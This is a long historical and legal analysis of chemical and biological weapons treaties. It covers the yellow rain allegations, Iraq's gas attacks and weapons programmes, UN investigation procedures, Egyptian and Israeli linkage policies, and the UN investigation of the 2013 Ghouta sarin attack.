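Chemical and biological arms control were never fully separate in practice. The Biological Weapons Convention could take effect only after Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States had all ratified it. Nixon sent it to the Senate in August 1972, but the Foreign Relations Committee put it aside because of the dispute over tear gas and herbicides under the Geneva Protocol, which held up American ratification for more than two years. The Senate approved both treaties on the same day in December 1974, and the convention took effect in March 1975. Britain and the Soviet Union also waited until early 1975 to ratify, so the Senate may not have been the only cause of the delay.

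### What the biological convention left to other treaties

Britain's draft had banned the use of biological weapons outright. The Soviet–American text left use to the Geneva Protocol and, in Article VIII, preserved states' obligations under it. The British ambassador, Henry Hainworth, objected in August 1971 that this also preserved their reservations. A state that had reserved a right to retaliate would keep a legal right to use weapons it had promised not to own. Other members might then suspect that innocent laboratory work was preparation for retaliation, which would weaken the convention. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff also regretted the lack of a ban on use, in a memorandum that CBW Events reproduces.

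Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, points out that a state can also join the convention without joining the Protocol. It has then promised never to possess biological weapons but has not expressly promised not to use them. Laos was in this position for 14 years. The gap is narrow in practice, but China called it a defect when it joined in 1984, and in 1996 Iran proposed adding use to the convention's title and first article. Many members opposed the change because it might open other articles to renegotiation. Some also feared that a state that did not accept the amendment would seem to condone the use of biological weapons.

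The negotiators also dropped a British proposal for the UN Secretary-General to investigate complaints of biological attack. In November 1971 Greville Janner, a member of parliament, asked the government to try to restore it. Hansard (1971) records the minister's reply that trying to reopen the wording could put the treaty at risk. The General Assembly took up a similar idea about ten years later, after the allegations from Laos and Cambodia.

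On chemical weapons, Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention only obliges members to negotiate in good faith toward "early agreement" on a ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, almost 21 years after the biological one, and took effect in 1997. Until then, no general treaty barred states from making, storing or selling chemical weapons other than toxins.

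Inspection was still the main difficulty. According to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States declared the locations of all its chemical weapons factories only in July 1988. It held a trial inspection at a private American chemical plant in February 1989, and the Soviet Union and other countries then held similar trials.

The Soviet warning about a chemical arms race was partly right. The United States, which had stopped making chemical weapons in 1969, started again in 1987, and by then American officials thought that as many as 20 states had them or were trying to get them. But a joint treaty would have needed the same inspections as a chemical treaty, so it would probably have delayed the biological ban by about two decades, until the 1990s, though the Soviet Union secretly violated the ban throughout that time.

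### Yellow rain and the treaties in force

After communist forces took power in Laos in 1975, many Hmong, a mountain people who had fought on the American side, fled to Thailand. Some described aircraft releasing a yellow powder or liquid, followed by illness and death. Similar reports came from Cambodia, which Vietnam invaded in December 1978, and from Afghanistan. In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, announced that a leaf and stem from Cambodia contained trichothecenes, toxins that certain moulds produce. He accused the Soviet Union of supplying them to its allies. In March 1982 his department reported 261 attacks and 6,504 deaths in Laos since 1975, and 124 attacks and 981 deaths in Cambodia since 1978. American officials reported further attacks into 1983.

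The Defense Intelligence Agency's 1986 booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention by producing toxins and transferring them to its allies, and of breaking the Geneva Protocol by using chemical and toxic substances in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. The table shows which treaties the four states had joined in the years of the alleged attacks. The Protocol dates come from the Dutch Treaty Database.

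| Years | Soviet Union | Vietnam | Laos | Cambodia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–79 | Protocol and convention | neither; signatory of the convention | convention only | neither; signatory of the convention |
| 1980 | Protocol and convention | convention from 20 June, Protocol from 15 December | convention only | neither; signatory of the convention |
| 1981–82 | Protocol and convention | Protocol and convention | convention only | neither; signatory of the convention |
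| 1983 | Protocol and convention | Protocol and convention | convention only | both from March, but the Protocol accession was disputed |

Before March 1983, neither Laos nor Cambodia was a member of the Protocol, and Afghanistan did not join until December 1986. The Soviet Union had limited its promise to other members, so it had no duty under the Protocol toward any of the three countries at the time of the main allegations. Cambodia's accession settled little, because it came from a coalition in exile while a government installed by Vietnam ran most of the country, and 13 states objected to the accession. The American charge under the Protocol was therefore weak as treaty law and needed support from the customary ban on use.

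The charge under the biological convention was much stronger, if the facts were right. The Soviet Union and Laos had promised never to hold toxins as weapons, whoever the enemy was. Article III also forbids members to transfer them to "any recipient whatsoever", so it did not matter that Vietnam had not yet joined when the alleged supply began.

The charge under the convention depended on the yellow material being a toxin. If it had been mustard gas, the Soviet Union could have made it and given it to Vietnam without breaking the convention, leaving only the weak charge under the Protocol. Because negotiators had separated biological and chemical weapons in 1972, a laboratory's identification of the substance determined which treaty applied and whether the supplier had violated it.

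Earlier membership of the Protocol would have done little for the Hmong. They were fighting their own government and its Vietnamese allies, and Zanders reads the Protocol as not protecting insurgents. The conflict in Cambodia was different, at least at first, because Vietnam had invaded another state. If both states had belonged to the Protocol in 1978, a gas attack by one on the other would have clearly violated it.

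### What fell on the refugees

On 12 December 1980 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate the allegations with the help of medical and technical experts. Vietnam joined the Protocol three days later, which may have been a coincidence. The experts, led by an Egyptian general, Esmat Ezz, could not get into Laos, Cambodia or Afghanistan. They interviewed refugees in Thailand and Pakistan and had to rely largely on samples others had collected. In their final report, in December 1982, they said that the allegations were unproven, but that they could not disregard circumstantial evidence of some toxic chemical in some cases.

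By then, scientists had noticed that the yellow spots contained large amounts of pollen. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, studied them with a group that included the bee specialist Thomas Seeley and the pollen specialist Joan Nowicke. The pollen grains had lost their protein, as they do when a bee digests them, and the spots matched the droppings of wild Southeast Asian honeybees. These bees leave their nests in large numbers to defecate, often so high up that people below see only the yellow drops. In 1984 members of the group went to Thailand and were caught in one of these showers. Chinese scientists had already given the same explanation for a yellow rain in eastern China in the 1970s.

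The toxin finding also proved unreliable. Most of the positive results came from a single university laboratory in Minnesota. In 1986 the British government said that its laboratory had found no trichothecenes in the samples it tested, and a US Army laboratory could not confirm the Minnesota results. The moulds that produce these toxins also grow naturally on crops, so a trace of toxin in somebody's blood could have come from food. American officials suggested that the attackers had deliberately mixed pollen into the toxin, but did not explain why they would have used pollen that bees had already digested.

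Bee droppings explain the spots but not every illness and death that the refugees described. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reviewed declassified American records in 2007 and concluded that the testimony and medical evidence pointed to attacks with some toxic agent. Many Hmong survivors also reject the bee explanation. Laotian or Vietnamese forces may have used tear gas or another chemical, which the droppings do not rule out. But no investigator has found a toxin munition, and the refugees were also hungry, sick and under ordinary bombardment.

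The Protocol's coverage therefore had a gap, but the evidence that anyone exploited it is poor. The accusations more clearly damaged confidence in the biological convention. Alleging the use of a toxin, rather than a chemical agent, turned a complaint about conduct in a distant war into a charge that one of the convention's founders had broken it. In the 1980s American officials cited yellow rain as evidence that the convention could not be enforced, and the American government has never formally withdrawn the charge.

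### Iraq's chemical attacks and its suppliers

The main facts about Iraq are not in dispute. Iraq had belonged to the Geneva Protocol since 1931, and Iran since 1929. Iraq had signed the biological convention in May 1972 but had not ratified it. No treaty yet banned possession of chemical weapons.

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980 and used gas on a large scale from 1983. It later told UN inspectors that by 1988 its forces had used about 19,500 chemical bombs, 54,000 artillery shells and 27,000 rockets. These weapons killed or injured about 100,000 Iranian soldiers, by the usual estimate. In July 1988 the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted using gas but said that Iran had used it first. The release clause in Iraq's reservation to the Protocol allowed this defence. UN experts saw some injured Iraqi soldiers but could not establish that Iranian weapons had injured them. Without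 proof that Iran had used gas first, the Protocol applied in full between the two countries, and Iraq violated it, as Italy had in Ethiopia.

On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft dropped gas on Halabja, a Kurdish town inside Iraq that Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had just captured, killing between 3,200 and 5,000 people, most of them civilians. The attack on Halabja was at least part of the war with Iran, but Iraqi forces also gassed Kurdish villages where no Iranian troops were fighting, including after the ceasefire that August. A lawyer for Iraq could have claimed that the Protocol did not cover attacks on Iraq's own citizens. That argument concerned the type of conflict the Protocol covered, so having more members would not have answered it.

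The lack of a chemical weapons treaty mattered most for trade. Companies in West Germany and other countries sold Iraq production equipment and raw materials, which Iraq usually said were for pesticides. Much of this trade was legal when it began, since no treaty forbade it and few governments required export licences for the chemicals. In March 1984, UN experts confirmed that Iran had been attacked with chemical weapons. Supplier governments then introduced export controls, which they began to coordinate in 1985 through what became the Australia Group.

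A seller could still commit a crime by helping someone use the weapons. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for continuing to sell Iraq a raw material for mustard gas when he knew what it was for. The case took almost twenty years to reach court and depended on proving what he knew.

A chemical weapons convention in force by 1980 would have restrained Iraq's suppliers even if Iraq had not joined. The 1993 convention forbids members to help anyone make chemical weapons and requires them to pass laws that bind their own companies. Iraq could have told the same lies about pesticides, but exporting governments would have had a duty to check. The long wait for a chemical treaty is therefore a more likely source of harm than Iraq's absence from any treaty that existed.

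Trade in biological supplies is a useful comparison because a treaty on biological weapons already existed. In the 1980s an American culture collection shipped bacterial samples to Iraqi institutions under US government licences, and European firms sold laboratory supplies. The United States and Britain were members of the biological convention at the time. Its ban on transfers covers only items without a peaceful justification, and Iraq said it needed the supplies for medicine and research. Goldblat notes a tension between the ban and Article X, which gives members the right to take part in the "fullest possible" exchange of biological materials for peaceful purposes. If Iraq had ratified in 1975, it would have had that right, and its purchases might have been easier.

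### Iraq's biological programme and resolution 687

Iraq began work on biological weapons in the 1970s and expanded it from 1985. In December 1990, as it prepared for war over Kuwait, it filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with germs and toxins, but it did not use them.

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*, the programme violated Iraq's commitments as a signatory. That is probably right, since producing a new arsenal is hard to reconcile with a signatory's duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose. But other states had no treaty procedure for holding Iraq to that duty.

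On 3 April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, the Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. The resolution ordered Iraq to accept the destruction of all its chemical and biological weapons under international supervision and created a Special Commission to inspect the country. It only "invited" Iraq to ratify the Biological Weapons Convention, but it also kept sanctions in place until Iraq had disarmed, so Iraq could not easily refuse. Iraq deposited its ratification in Moscow on 19 June 1991.

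Two months before it ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in June 1991, Iraq told the UN that it had no biological weapons. It later said that it had secretly destroyed its filled bombs and warheads that summer, after ratifying. Goldblat writes that a state that joined after the treaty took effect had to have destroyed its weapons by the time it joined. If Iraq's dates are right, it would have been in violation from its first day as a member.

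The Special Commission could go to any site in Iraq, question scientists and demand documents, but still needed four years to uncover the biological weapons programme. Inspectors found records showing that Iraq had imported far more laboratory supplies than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. It did not admit filling bombs and warheads with them until August, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

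Ratifying the biological convention earlier would not have exposed Iraq to any of this scrutiny, because the convention had no inspectors and did not require members to declare whether they owned biological weapons. Members agreed to exchange information annually only in 1986, and many never submitted any. Iraq lied to the Special Commission while under sanctions, so it would presumably have lied in these exchanges too.

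Iraq's membership in the convention would have given other states two legal rights. Article VI lets a member complain to the Security Council about a violation by another member, so Iran could not have used it against Iraq. Article VII promises help to a member endangered by a violation of the convention. Read literally, that excludes an attack by a non-member, which has no duties under the convention to violate. Either gap might have mattered if Iraq had attacked Iran with biological weapons. But a complaint needed evidence that Iran did not have. The Council had proof of Iraqi gas attacks from 1984 onward, yet it never imposed sanctions for them during the war.

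Iraq has since become a fairly ordinary member of the BWC. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2024) lists it among nine Middle Eastern states that regularly submit annual reports. Iraq joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2009.

### The origin of the Secretary-General's Mechanism

Yellow rain and the Iran–Iraq War led the UN to create a way of investigating attacks regardless of which treaties states had joined. On 13 December 1982, less than two weeks after the final report on yellow rain, the General Assembly adopted resolution 37/98 D. It asked the Secretary-General to investigate possible violations of the Geneva Protocol, or of the corresponding customary rules, that any UN member brought to his attention, and to keep lists of experts and laboratories. The Soviet Union and its allies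 voted against it, arguing that the Assembly, where states outside the Protocol could also vote, was in effect rewriting a treaty that only its members could change.

In March 1984, during the Iran-Iraq war, Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar sent four specialists from Australia, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland to Iran at its government's request. He acted on his own authority because of the dispute over the 1982 resolution. The team spent about a week in Iran, examined patients and an unexploded bomb, and concluded that the weapons contained mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun. Its report did not name the attacker, but a 1986 mission named Iraq. The yellow rain experts had reached no firm result in two years. The governments of Laos and Cambodia had kept them out, whereas Iran gave the 1984 team access to fresh evidence.

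In November 1987 the General Assembly adopted resolution 42/37 C without a vote. It covered chemical, biological and toxin weapons together, so investigators no longer had to know the type of agent before starting. The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018) says the Security Council and the General Assembly endorsed the mechanism in 1988. A group of experts wrote detailed procedures in 1989, and the Assembly endorsed them in December 1990.

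An investigation under these rules runs roughly as follows:

1. **Report.** A UN member tells the Secretary-General that someone may have used chemical, biological or toxin weapons. Goldblat notes that individuals and private organisations cannot start an investigation.
2. **Decision.** The Secretary-General decides whether the report justifies an investigation, with advice from expert consultants if needed.
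3. **Fieldwork.** A team drawn from the list of experts visits the site if it can, interviews witnesses, examines patients and sends samples to laboratories on the list.
4. **Findings.** The team reports to the Secretary-General, who passes the findings to UN members. The mechanism itself cannot punish anyone.

If these rules had existed in 1975, the Hmong allegations would have qualified even though Laos was not a party to the Protocol and nobody knew what the yellow material was.

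The war also brought the Protocol new members. In January 1989 governments met in Paris to reaffirm the ban on chemical weapons. The Dutch Treaty Database lists 12 states that joined between December 1988 and December 1989, including Laos and both Koreas. Honduras and Andorra have joined since April 2025, raising the count from 146 to 148.

Goldblat pointed out a weakness in using the mechanism to investigate biological attacks. The disease may look like a natural outbreak, and investigators may be unable to tell who caused it. Access is a problem for every kind of weapon, because the procedures rest on General Assembly resolutions, and the Assembly cannot order a state to admit investigators. In September 1988, when Kurdish survivors of new gas attacks were fleeing from Iraq into Turkey, the Secretary-General asked both governments to receive a team of experts, and both refused.

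## Egypt and Israel, and refusing one treaty because of another

In January 1989, governments met in Paris to reaffirm the Geneva Protocol after Iraq's gas attacks. Arab governments threatened not to sign the final document unless it mentioned a ban on nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. They were thinking of Israel. The Soviet Union armed several of the Arab governments, but the day before the conference closed, its deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, refused to support tying a chemical ban to a nuclear one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Rebuff Arabs on Nuclear Issue*. The Arab delegations dropped the demand overnight, and all 149 governments accepted the text.

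The demand was an early form of linkage. Arab governments wanted Israel to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which lets five states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep nuclear weapons and requires all other members to have none and to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Egypt ratified the treaty in 1981, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. Israel has never joined, and it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, though nearly all outside experts believe it has them. Neither state belongs to the chemical or the biological convention.

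### Egypt's terms

In April 1990 President Hosni Mubarak proposed a Middle East without nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, in which every state would accept the same duties and checks. The Trench's *Regional security and the Chemical Weapons Convention* traces how this became a common Arab position. At a summit in Baghdad that May, Arab leaders declared that eliminating only one of the three types of weapon would be selective. Saddam Hussein, whose forces had gassed Halabja two years before, hosted the summit. In September 1992, when the chemical convention was almost ready, the council of the Arab League tied it to progress on Mubarak's zone and to Israel's acceptance of the nuclear treaty. Twelve days later, Egypt's foreign minister, Amr Moussa, told the UN General Assembly that Arab states supported the convention, but only as part of regional disarmament.

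The convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993. The Arab League had voted unanimously two days earlier to stay away, according to a chronology by the Institute for Palestine Studies. But on the eve of the ceremony, the League's secretary-general, Esmat Abdel-Maguid, said that some Arab states would sign after all, The Independent reported. The Roanoke Times' *Arab States Missing as Nations Ban Chemical Weapons* (1993) names Morocco, Algeria, Mauritania and Tunisia. Egypt has never signed the convention.

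Egyptian delegates have repeated these terms for decades. In October 2000, according to the UN General Assembly's *Official Records* (2000), the Egyptian delegate Khairat said that for once his government agreed with Israel, because both wanted the chemical convention to apply to the whole region with checks that everyone accepted. But he said Egypt would consider the chemical and biological conventions only together with the nuclear treaty. He did not demand a vote on that year's resolution supporting the chemical convention, but he said Egypt was not part of the consensus behind it.

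Egypt signed the biological convention in 1972, long before Mubarak's proposal. Its reason for not ratifying is slightly different, because Egypt was asking Israel to join the same treaty as well as another one. UN Geneva's *Sixth Review Conference on Biological Weapons Convention Concludes General Debate* (2006) records Egypt's complaints about Israel's nuclear weapons and Israel's refusal to sign the biological convention.

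### Israel's terms

Israel signed the chemical convention at the Paris ceremony. Iran Watch's *Israeli Policy on the Chemical Weapons Convention* attributes the decision partly to Iraq's chemical threats during the 1991 Gulf War and partly to American pressure. In *Address by Foreign Minister Peres at the Signing Ceremony*, Peres (1993) proposed a region free of missiles and of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Mubarak had proposed something similar, but the two governments disagreed about which steps should come first.

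*Israel's Approach to Regional Security, Arms Control and Disarmament* (Bentsur, 1997) gives the fullest account of the sequence of steps Israel wanted. Bentsur, the director general of Israel's foreign ministry, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that peace had to come first. Neighbours would begin with small steps to build trust. Once all states in the region had peaceful relations, Israel would negotiate directly with them on a zone without nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or ballistic missiles, where each side could check the others. He said that global treaties could not replace this, and that one state in the region had already violated the nuclear treaty it had joined.

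He also described Israel as a small, densely populated country facing heavily armed opponents, and said that "offsetting capabilities" should make up for such weaknesses. He did not say what these capabilities were, but the phrase would fit a nuclear arsenal well.

According to The Trench, observers had expected Israel to ratify the chemical convention that summer. Bentsur explained that none of the Arab states known or suspected to have chemical weapons had signed it, and that the most important of them had said they would stay out even if Israel ratified. There may have been other reasons. The Trench mentions doubts about whether the convention would let Israeli troops keep using tear gas, at a time when their clashes with Palestinians were getting worse. Mills (2002), in *Preventing Chemical Warfare and Terrorism*, found that the trade ministry wanted to ratify, with some support from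 the foreign ministry, and that the defence ministry resisted even a review of the question.

Israeli officials have said much less about the biological convention. Bentsur's insistence on effective verification implies one objection, since that convention has no inspectors.

Israel's complaint about its neighbours has changed since 1997. In 2013, shortly before Syria joined the chemical convention, foreign ministry spokesman Yigal Palmor still objected that other states in the region had not joined, and that some of them did not recognise Israel and called for its destruction (The Forward, *Israel Won't Ratify Chemical Arms Treaty Before Its Neighbors Do, Officials Say*). Ephraim (2022), speaking for Israel at the OPCW, hoped that "others in the region" would join, although by then Egypt was the only one that had not. In *Thirtieth session of the Conference of the State Parties*, Eshcar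 (2025) complained instead about states that had already joined. He described a "culture of non-compliance" in the Middle East and accused Iran, a member since 1997, of secretly making weapons from medical drugs and giving them to allied armed groups. Iran denies having such a programme. Eshcar praised the convention but did not mention ratifying it.

A condition looks like an excuse if it changes when other states have nearly met it. But the circumstances changed too, because Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013.

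### What a refusal can buy

Supporters of linkage argue that a state which joins the chemical convention early gives up its bargaining power, because once it has destroyed its weapons it has nothing left to trade. Egypt promised in 1981 not to acquire nuclear weapons, and Israel did not follow. In a later submission to the UN, Egypt called the result a "dangerous imbalance". Joining the chemical convention would also end any uncertainty about Egyptian chemical weapons, and that uncertainty may deter an enemy. Mills reports that some observers in the region thought Egypt wanted to keep a chemical option against Israel's presumed nuclear one.

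This strategy can succeed only if Israel wants Egypt to join the chemical convention badly enough to give up nuclear weapons in return. That is unlikely, judging by Bentsur's speech. He listed conventional armies, missiles, terrorism and Israel's geography as dangers alongside chemical weapons, and most of these dangers would remain even if the region had no chemical weapons.

Each government has also set a condition that the other could not meet by joining the chemical convention. Egypt wants Israel to join the nuclear treaty, and Israel wants peace and reliable compliance across the region. Even if both joined the chemical and biological conventions on the same day, neither would get all it had asked for. Bentsur was therefore right that Israeli ratification would not persuade the main Arab holdouts to join, but only because they had asked for something else.

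Meanwhile, neither Egypt nor Israel has to give up any chemical or biological weapons it may have, and if either has no chemical weapons, it cannot use OPCW inspections to prove it.

### The Arab states that joined anyway

The Arab governments that joined the chemical convention did so while Israel was outside the nuclear treaty, so they did not treat Israel's membership of that treaty as a real condition. The table shows when each of the Arab League's 22 members ratified or acceded.

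| Year | Arab League members joining the Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|
| 1995 | Oman, Algeria, Morocco |
| 1996 | Saudi Arabia |
| 1997 | Tunisia, Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, Jordan |
| 1998 | Mauritania |
| 1999 | Sudan |
| 2000 | Yemen, United Arab Emirates |
| 2004 | Libya |
| 2006 | Djibouti, Comoros |
| 2008 | Lebanon |
| 2009 | Iraq |
| 2013 | Somalia, Syria |
| 2018 | Palestine |
| Not joined | Egypt |

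All 21 joined the convention while Israel was outside the nuclear treaty. The Trench points out that the League's resolution did not forbid this, since it expressed a shared political view and left each government to decide for itself. The Gulf states and the countries of north-west Africa had oil and chemical industries that would have suffered from trade restrictions on non-members. The convention also entitles members to assistance if someone attacks or threatens them with chemical weapons. That mattered to Jordan, which had never tried to make such weapons and lay between Israel, Syria and Iraq. Jordan joined after the OPCW's first head, José Bustani, gave it explicit assurances.

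Mills listed eight League members that still held to linkage in 2002: Egypt, Comoros, Djibouti, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Somalia and Syria. Libya joined after agreeing with the United States and Britain to give up its secret weapons programmes. Iraq joined after an American-led invasion removed Saddam Hussein, and Syria under threat of American air strikes. Linkage had given these governments a respectable reason to stay out, but they or their successors abandoned it without getting anything from Israel.

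The Trench goes further, arguing that the League's position gave Iraq, Libya and Syria a "safe haven" for their chemical programmes, and that Arab ambiguity about these weapons made Israel more reluctant to ratify. Bentsur's speech supports the claim about Israel, but the "safe haven" claim is probably too strong. The Security Council had ordered Iraq to disarm in 1991, regardless of the League's position, and Syria wanted a chemical deterrent against Israel for its own reasons. Without the League's resolution, both governments would have found their refusal harder to defend, but they would probably still have refused.

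It is unclear whether Egypt means what it says. Egypt also signed the African nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty and the nuclear test ban in 1996 but ratified neither. In a UN debate reproduced in Human Rights Voices' *First Committee on Disarmament*, Israel found it odd that Egypt should press others to join the nuclear treaty while staying out of the African treaty and the chemical convention. METO's *Egypt and the WMDFZ in the Middle East* also suggests that Egypt's motives may be more complicated than its official explanation. Still, Egypt has asked for the same zone since 1990, through several changes of president, and a state that only wanted to hide an arsenal would not need to host, draft and lobby for decades. Egypt could be sincere about the zone and also want a chemical option in the meantime.

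Mills expected linkage to fade. She wrote that with most of the League in the convention, Egypt might have no choice but to seek the zone by other means, and that trade losses might push Israel to ratify. The rest of the League has joined, but Egypt and Israel are still outside the convention.

### The Palestinian accession

Palestine became able to join treaties of this kind in November 2012, when the General Assembly recognised it as a non-member observer state. It deposited its accession to the chemical convention on 29 December 2017 and was due to become a member on 28 January 2018, but it withdrew the accession on 8 January. Arms Control Law's *Palestine's withdrawal of its instrument of accession to the CWC (Part 2)* (2018) notes that this was the only one of more than 50 treaties on which Palestine reversed itself. Its accession to the biological convention went ahead in January 2018.

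The UN had let states take back ratifications before, but only for treaties that had not yet taken effect for any state, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention had been in force for twenty years.

Nobody gave a reason, and OPCW staff were as surprised as everyone else. According to a rumour in The Hague, Egypt had talked the Palestinians out of joining. If true, one state would have imposed its linkage on another, but Arms Control Law found no evidence for the rumour. American law restricts funding for UN bodies that admit Palestine as a state, and the United States paid more than a quarter of the OPCW's budget. However, the OPCW is not a UN agency, and no American official was known to have threatened a cut. Palestinian leaders may also have wanted to avoid a dispute over Israel's use of tear gas in the occupied territories.

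A more mundane explanation is that the Palestinian government had not prepared for membership. It seems to have decided quickly to join, after President Trump announced in December 2017 that he would move the American embassy to Jerusalem. A new member has 30 days to submit detailed declarations and must name a place where inspectors can enter. For the West Bank, this could have been the crossing from Jordan. But Gaza borders only Egypt and Israel, both non-members, so inspectors might have needed permission from one of them to enter.

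Palestine acceded again on 17 May 2018 and became a member on 16 June. The four-month gap is about as long as a government might need for the paperwork, and the second accession makes lasting Egyptian pressure less likely. Joining gave Palestine a seat and a vote at OPCW meetings but did not solve the problem of access to Gaza. Israel, as a signatory, may speak at those meetings but not vote. In *ROR to the Fifth Review Conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Ephraim, 2023), Israel's ambassador called a Palestinian statement about Israel a "clear abuse of the Convention". Eshcar told the members in 2025 that Israel did not regard the Palestinian presence as proof of statehood.

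### Negotiating all three weapons together

If neither Egypt nor Israel will move first, they could in principle move together. They first discussed regional arms control directly in a working group that grew out of the Madrid peace conference of 1991. The group met from 1992 to 1995 and agreed on modest measures to build trust, but according to Mills it stalled largely because the two states could not agree about nuclear and chemical weapons. Bentsur blamed states that wanted to impose "an extraneous agenda". Israel never returned to such talks on terms that Egypt would accept.

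In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide whether to make it permanent. Arab members were reluctant to do so while Israel stayed out. They accepted the extension together with a resolution, sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia, that called for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Linkage was most successful here because the great powers wanted the extension and Arab votes could affect it. But Israel took no part in the bargain and had no obligations under it.

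The treaty's members agreed in 2010 to hold a conference on the zone in 2012, but it never took place. Their 2015 review conference broke down over a new deadline for that meeting. The Washington Times (2015) reported that Israel, which attended as an observer, blamed the Arab states for refusing to talk to it directly.

Arab states then turned to the General Assembly, where they could win a vote without Israel's agreement. In 2018 they proposed that the UN convene a conference on the zone every year until it produced a treaty. Israel's *Explanation of vote* (2018) called this a one-sided approach, chosen by states that knew Israel would not take part, and warned that Israel would no longer cooperate with regional arms-control initiatives. The Assembly approved the plan anyway. The conference first met in 2019, and the United Nations' *Conference on Establishing Middle East Zone Free of Nuclear,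 Other Mass Destruction* notes that Israel had refused to attend any session up to the fifth, in 2024. Twenty states, mostly Arab countries and Iran, attended the fifth session. Of the five recognised nuclear powers, all but the United States sent observers.

Egypt has given the conference a detailed proposal for resolving who goes first. *Statement by the Arab Republic of Egypt* (2022), from Egypt's Permanent Mission to the United Nations, proposed that a zone treaty take effect once every state in the region had ratified it. All of them would then have 12 months to join the nuclear treaty and both conventions. Egypt was also willing to discuss counting each state's 12 months from the date it joined the zone treaty. It called it impractical to demand that Israel disarm before the treaty took effect, since there would then be little need for the treaty. Nor did Egypt insist that foreign inspectors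 watch Israel dismantle warheads, because the inspectors might learn how to build them. Instead, the IAEA would check that Israel had declared all its nuclear material and put it to peaceful use.

Under this plan, Egypt would not have to join the chemical convention before Israel accepted nuclear disarmament, and Israel would not have to disarm while Egypt kept its own weapons options. The requirement that every state ratify also lets any state block the plan, even one that doesn't attend the meetings. The plan does not include the peace that Israel wants first.

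At the end of the sixth session, in November 2025, the UN Secretary-General praised "tangible and steady progress", according to the United Nations' *Encouraged by 'Tangible and Steady Progress', Secretary-General Assures Conference* (2025). That progress was among states that already agreed on most of the substance. UNIDIR's *Middle East WMD-Free Zone Documents Depository* records that Egypt used the session to urge Israel to attend and to ask that the nuclear treaty's 2026 review conference give the 1995 resolution the highest priority. Israel was no closer to joining by the end of 2025. At the seventh session, in November 2026, Iran's envoy still named Israel's refusal as a main obstacle, according to the Iranian news agency ABNA24's *Iran's UN envoy criticizes Western double standards over nuclear non-proliferation*. He also listed American and Israeli attacks on Iran in June 2025 and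 February 2026. Those attacks had made peace, which Israel sets as its first condition, more remote.

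## Syria inside the chemical ban and outside the biological one

Syria was among the Arab states that refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention while Israel stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had joined the Geneva Protocol in December 1968. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 but never ratified it. Until the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect for Syria on 14 October 2013, no treaty barred it from owning nerve agents, and the OPCW had no right to enter the country.

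In July 2012, sixteen months into Syria's civil war, the foreign ministry spokesman Jihad Makdissi said that the army was storing its chemical and biological weapons securely and would use them only against "external aggression". This would have been an admission of a violation if Syria had belonged to the chemical convention, but as a non-member it was free to keep the chemical weapons. Jeremias, Himmel and colleagues (2016) write in *Spotlight on Syria’s Biological Weapons* that at the time one could still suppose Makdissi had confused the two kinds of weapon, but that Syria's declaration of a toxin programme in 2014 clearly changed this.

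### How investigators reached Ghouta

In March 2013 a chemical attack killed people at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo. The Syrian government blamed rebels and asked the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, to investigate. Britain and France asked him to investigate other attacks that they suspected the government had carried out. Ban used the Secretary-General's Mechanism and appointed a Swedish scientist, Åke Sellström, to lead the investigating team.

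Most of Sellström's experts came from the OPCW. The chemical convention requires the OPCW to cooperate with the Secretary-General when an alleged attack involves a non-member, and to lend him its resources if he asks. Inspectors who could not enter Syria under their own treaty could therefore go there for the UN.

They still needed permission from the Syrian government, which wanted them to visit only Khan al-Assal, and the negotiations took about five months. The team reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days later, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, an area of rebel-held suburbs a few kilometres from the team's hotel. Sio (2026) puts the dead at more than 1,400, close to the American count at the time, though Britain and France could confirm only a few hundred. The government denied responsibility but agreed on 25 August to let the team into Ghouta. Over three visits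 during local ceasefires, the experts examined survivors, collected blood and soil, and measured rocket parts. On 16 September they reported clear and convincing evidence of sarin. Their mandate did not let them name the attacker. A separate UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2014 that the attackers had probably had access to the Syrian army's stockpile.

The UN's investigation at Ghouta supports the case for overlapping treaties, though Syria's own membership of the Geneva Protocol contributed little. Syria had refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, but the UN could investigate through a mechanism that grew out of the older Protocol, which has none. The General Assembly's 1987 resolution also lets the Secretary-General investigate possible breaches of customary law, so he could have acted even if Syria had joined neither treaty. It was also doubtful whether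 the Protocol covered a government's attack on its own population. And the experts were in Damascus only because the government had asked them to investigate an earlier attack that it blamed on its enemies. Without that request, they might have had to interview refugees across the border, as the yellow rain experts did.

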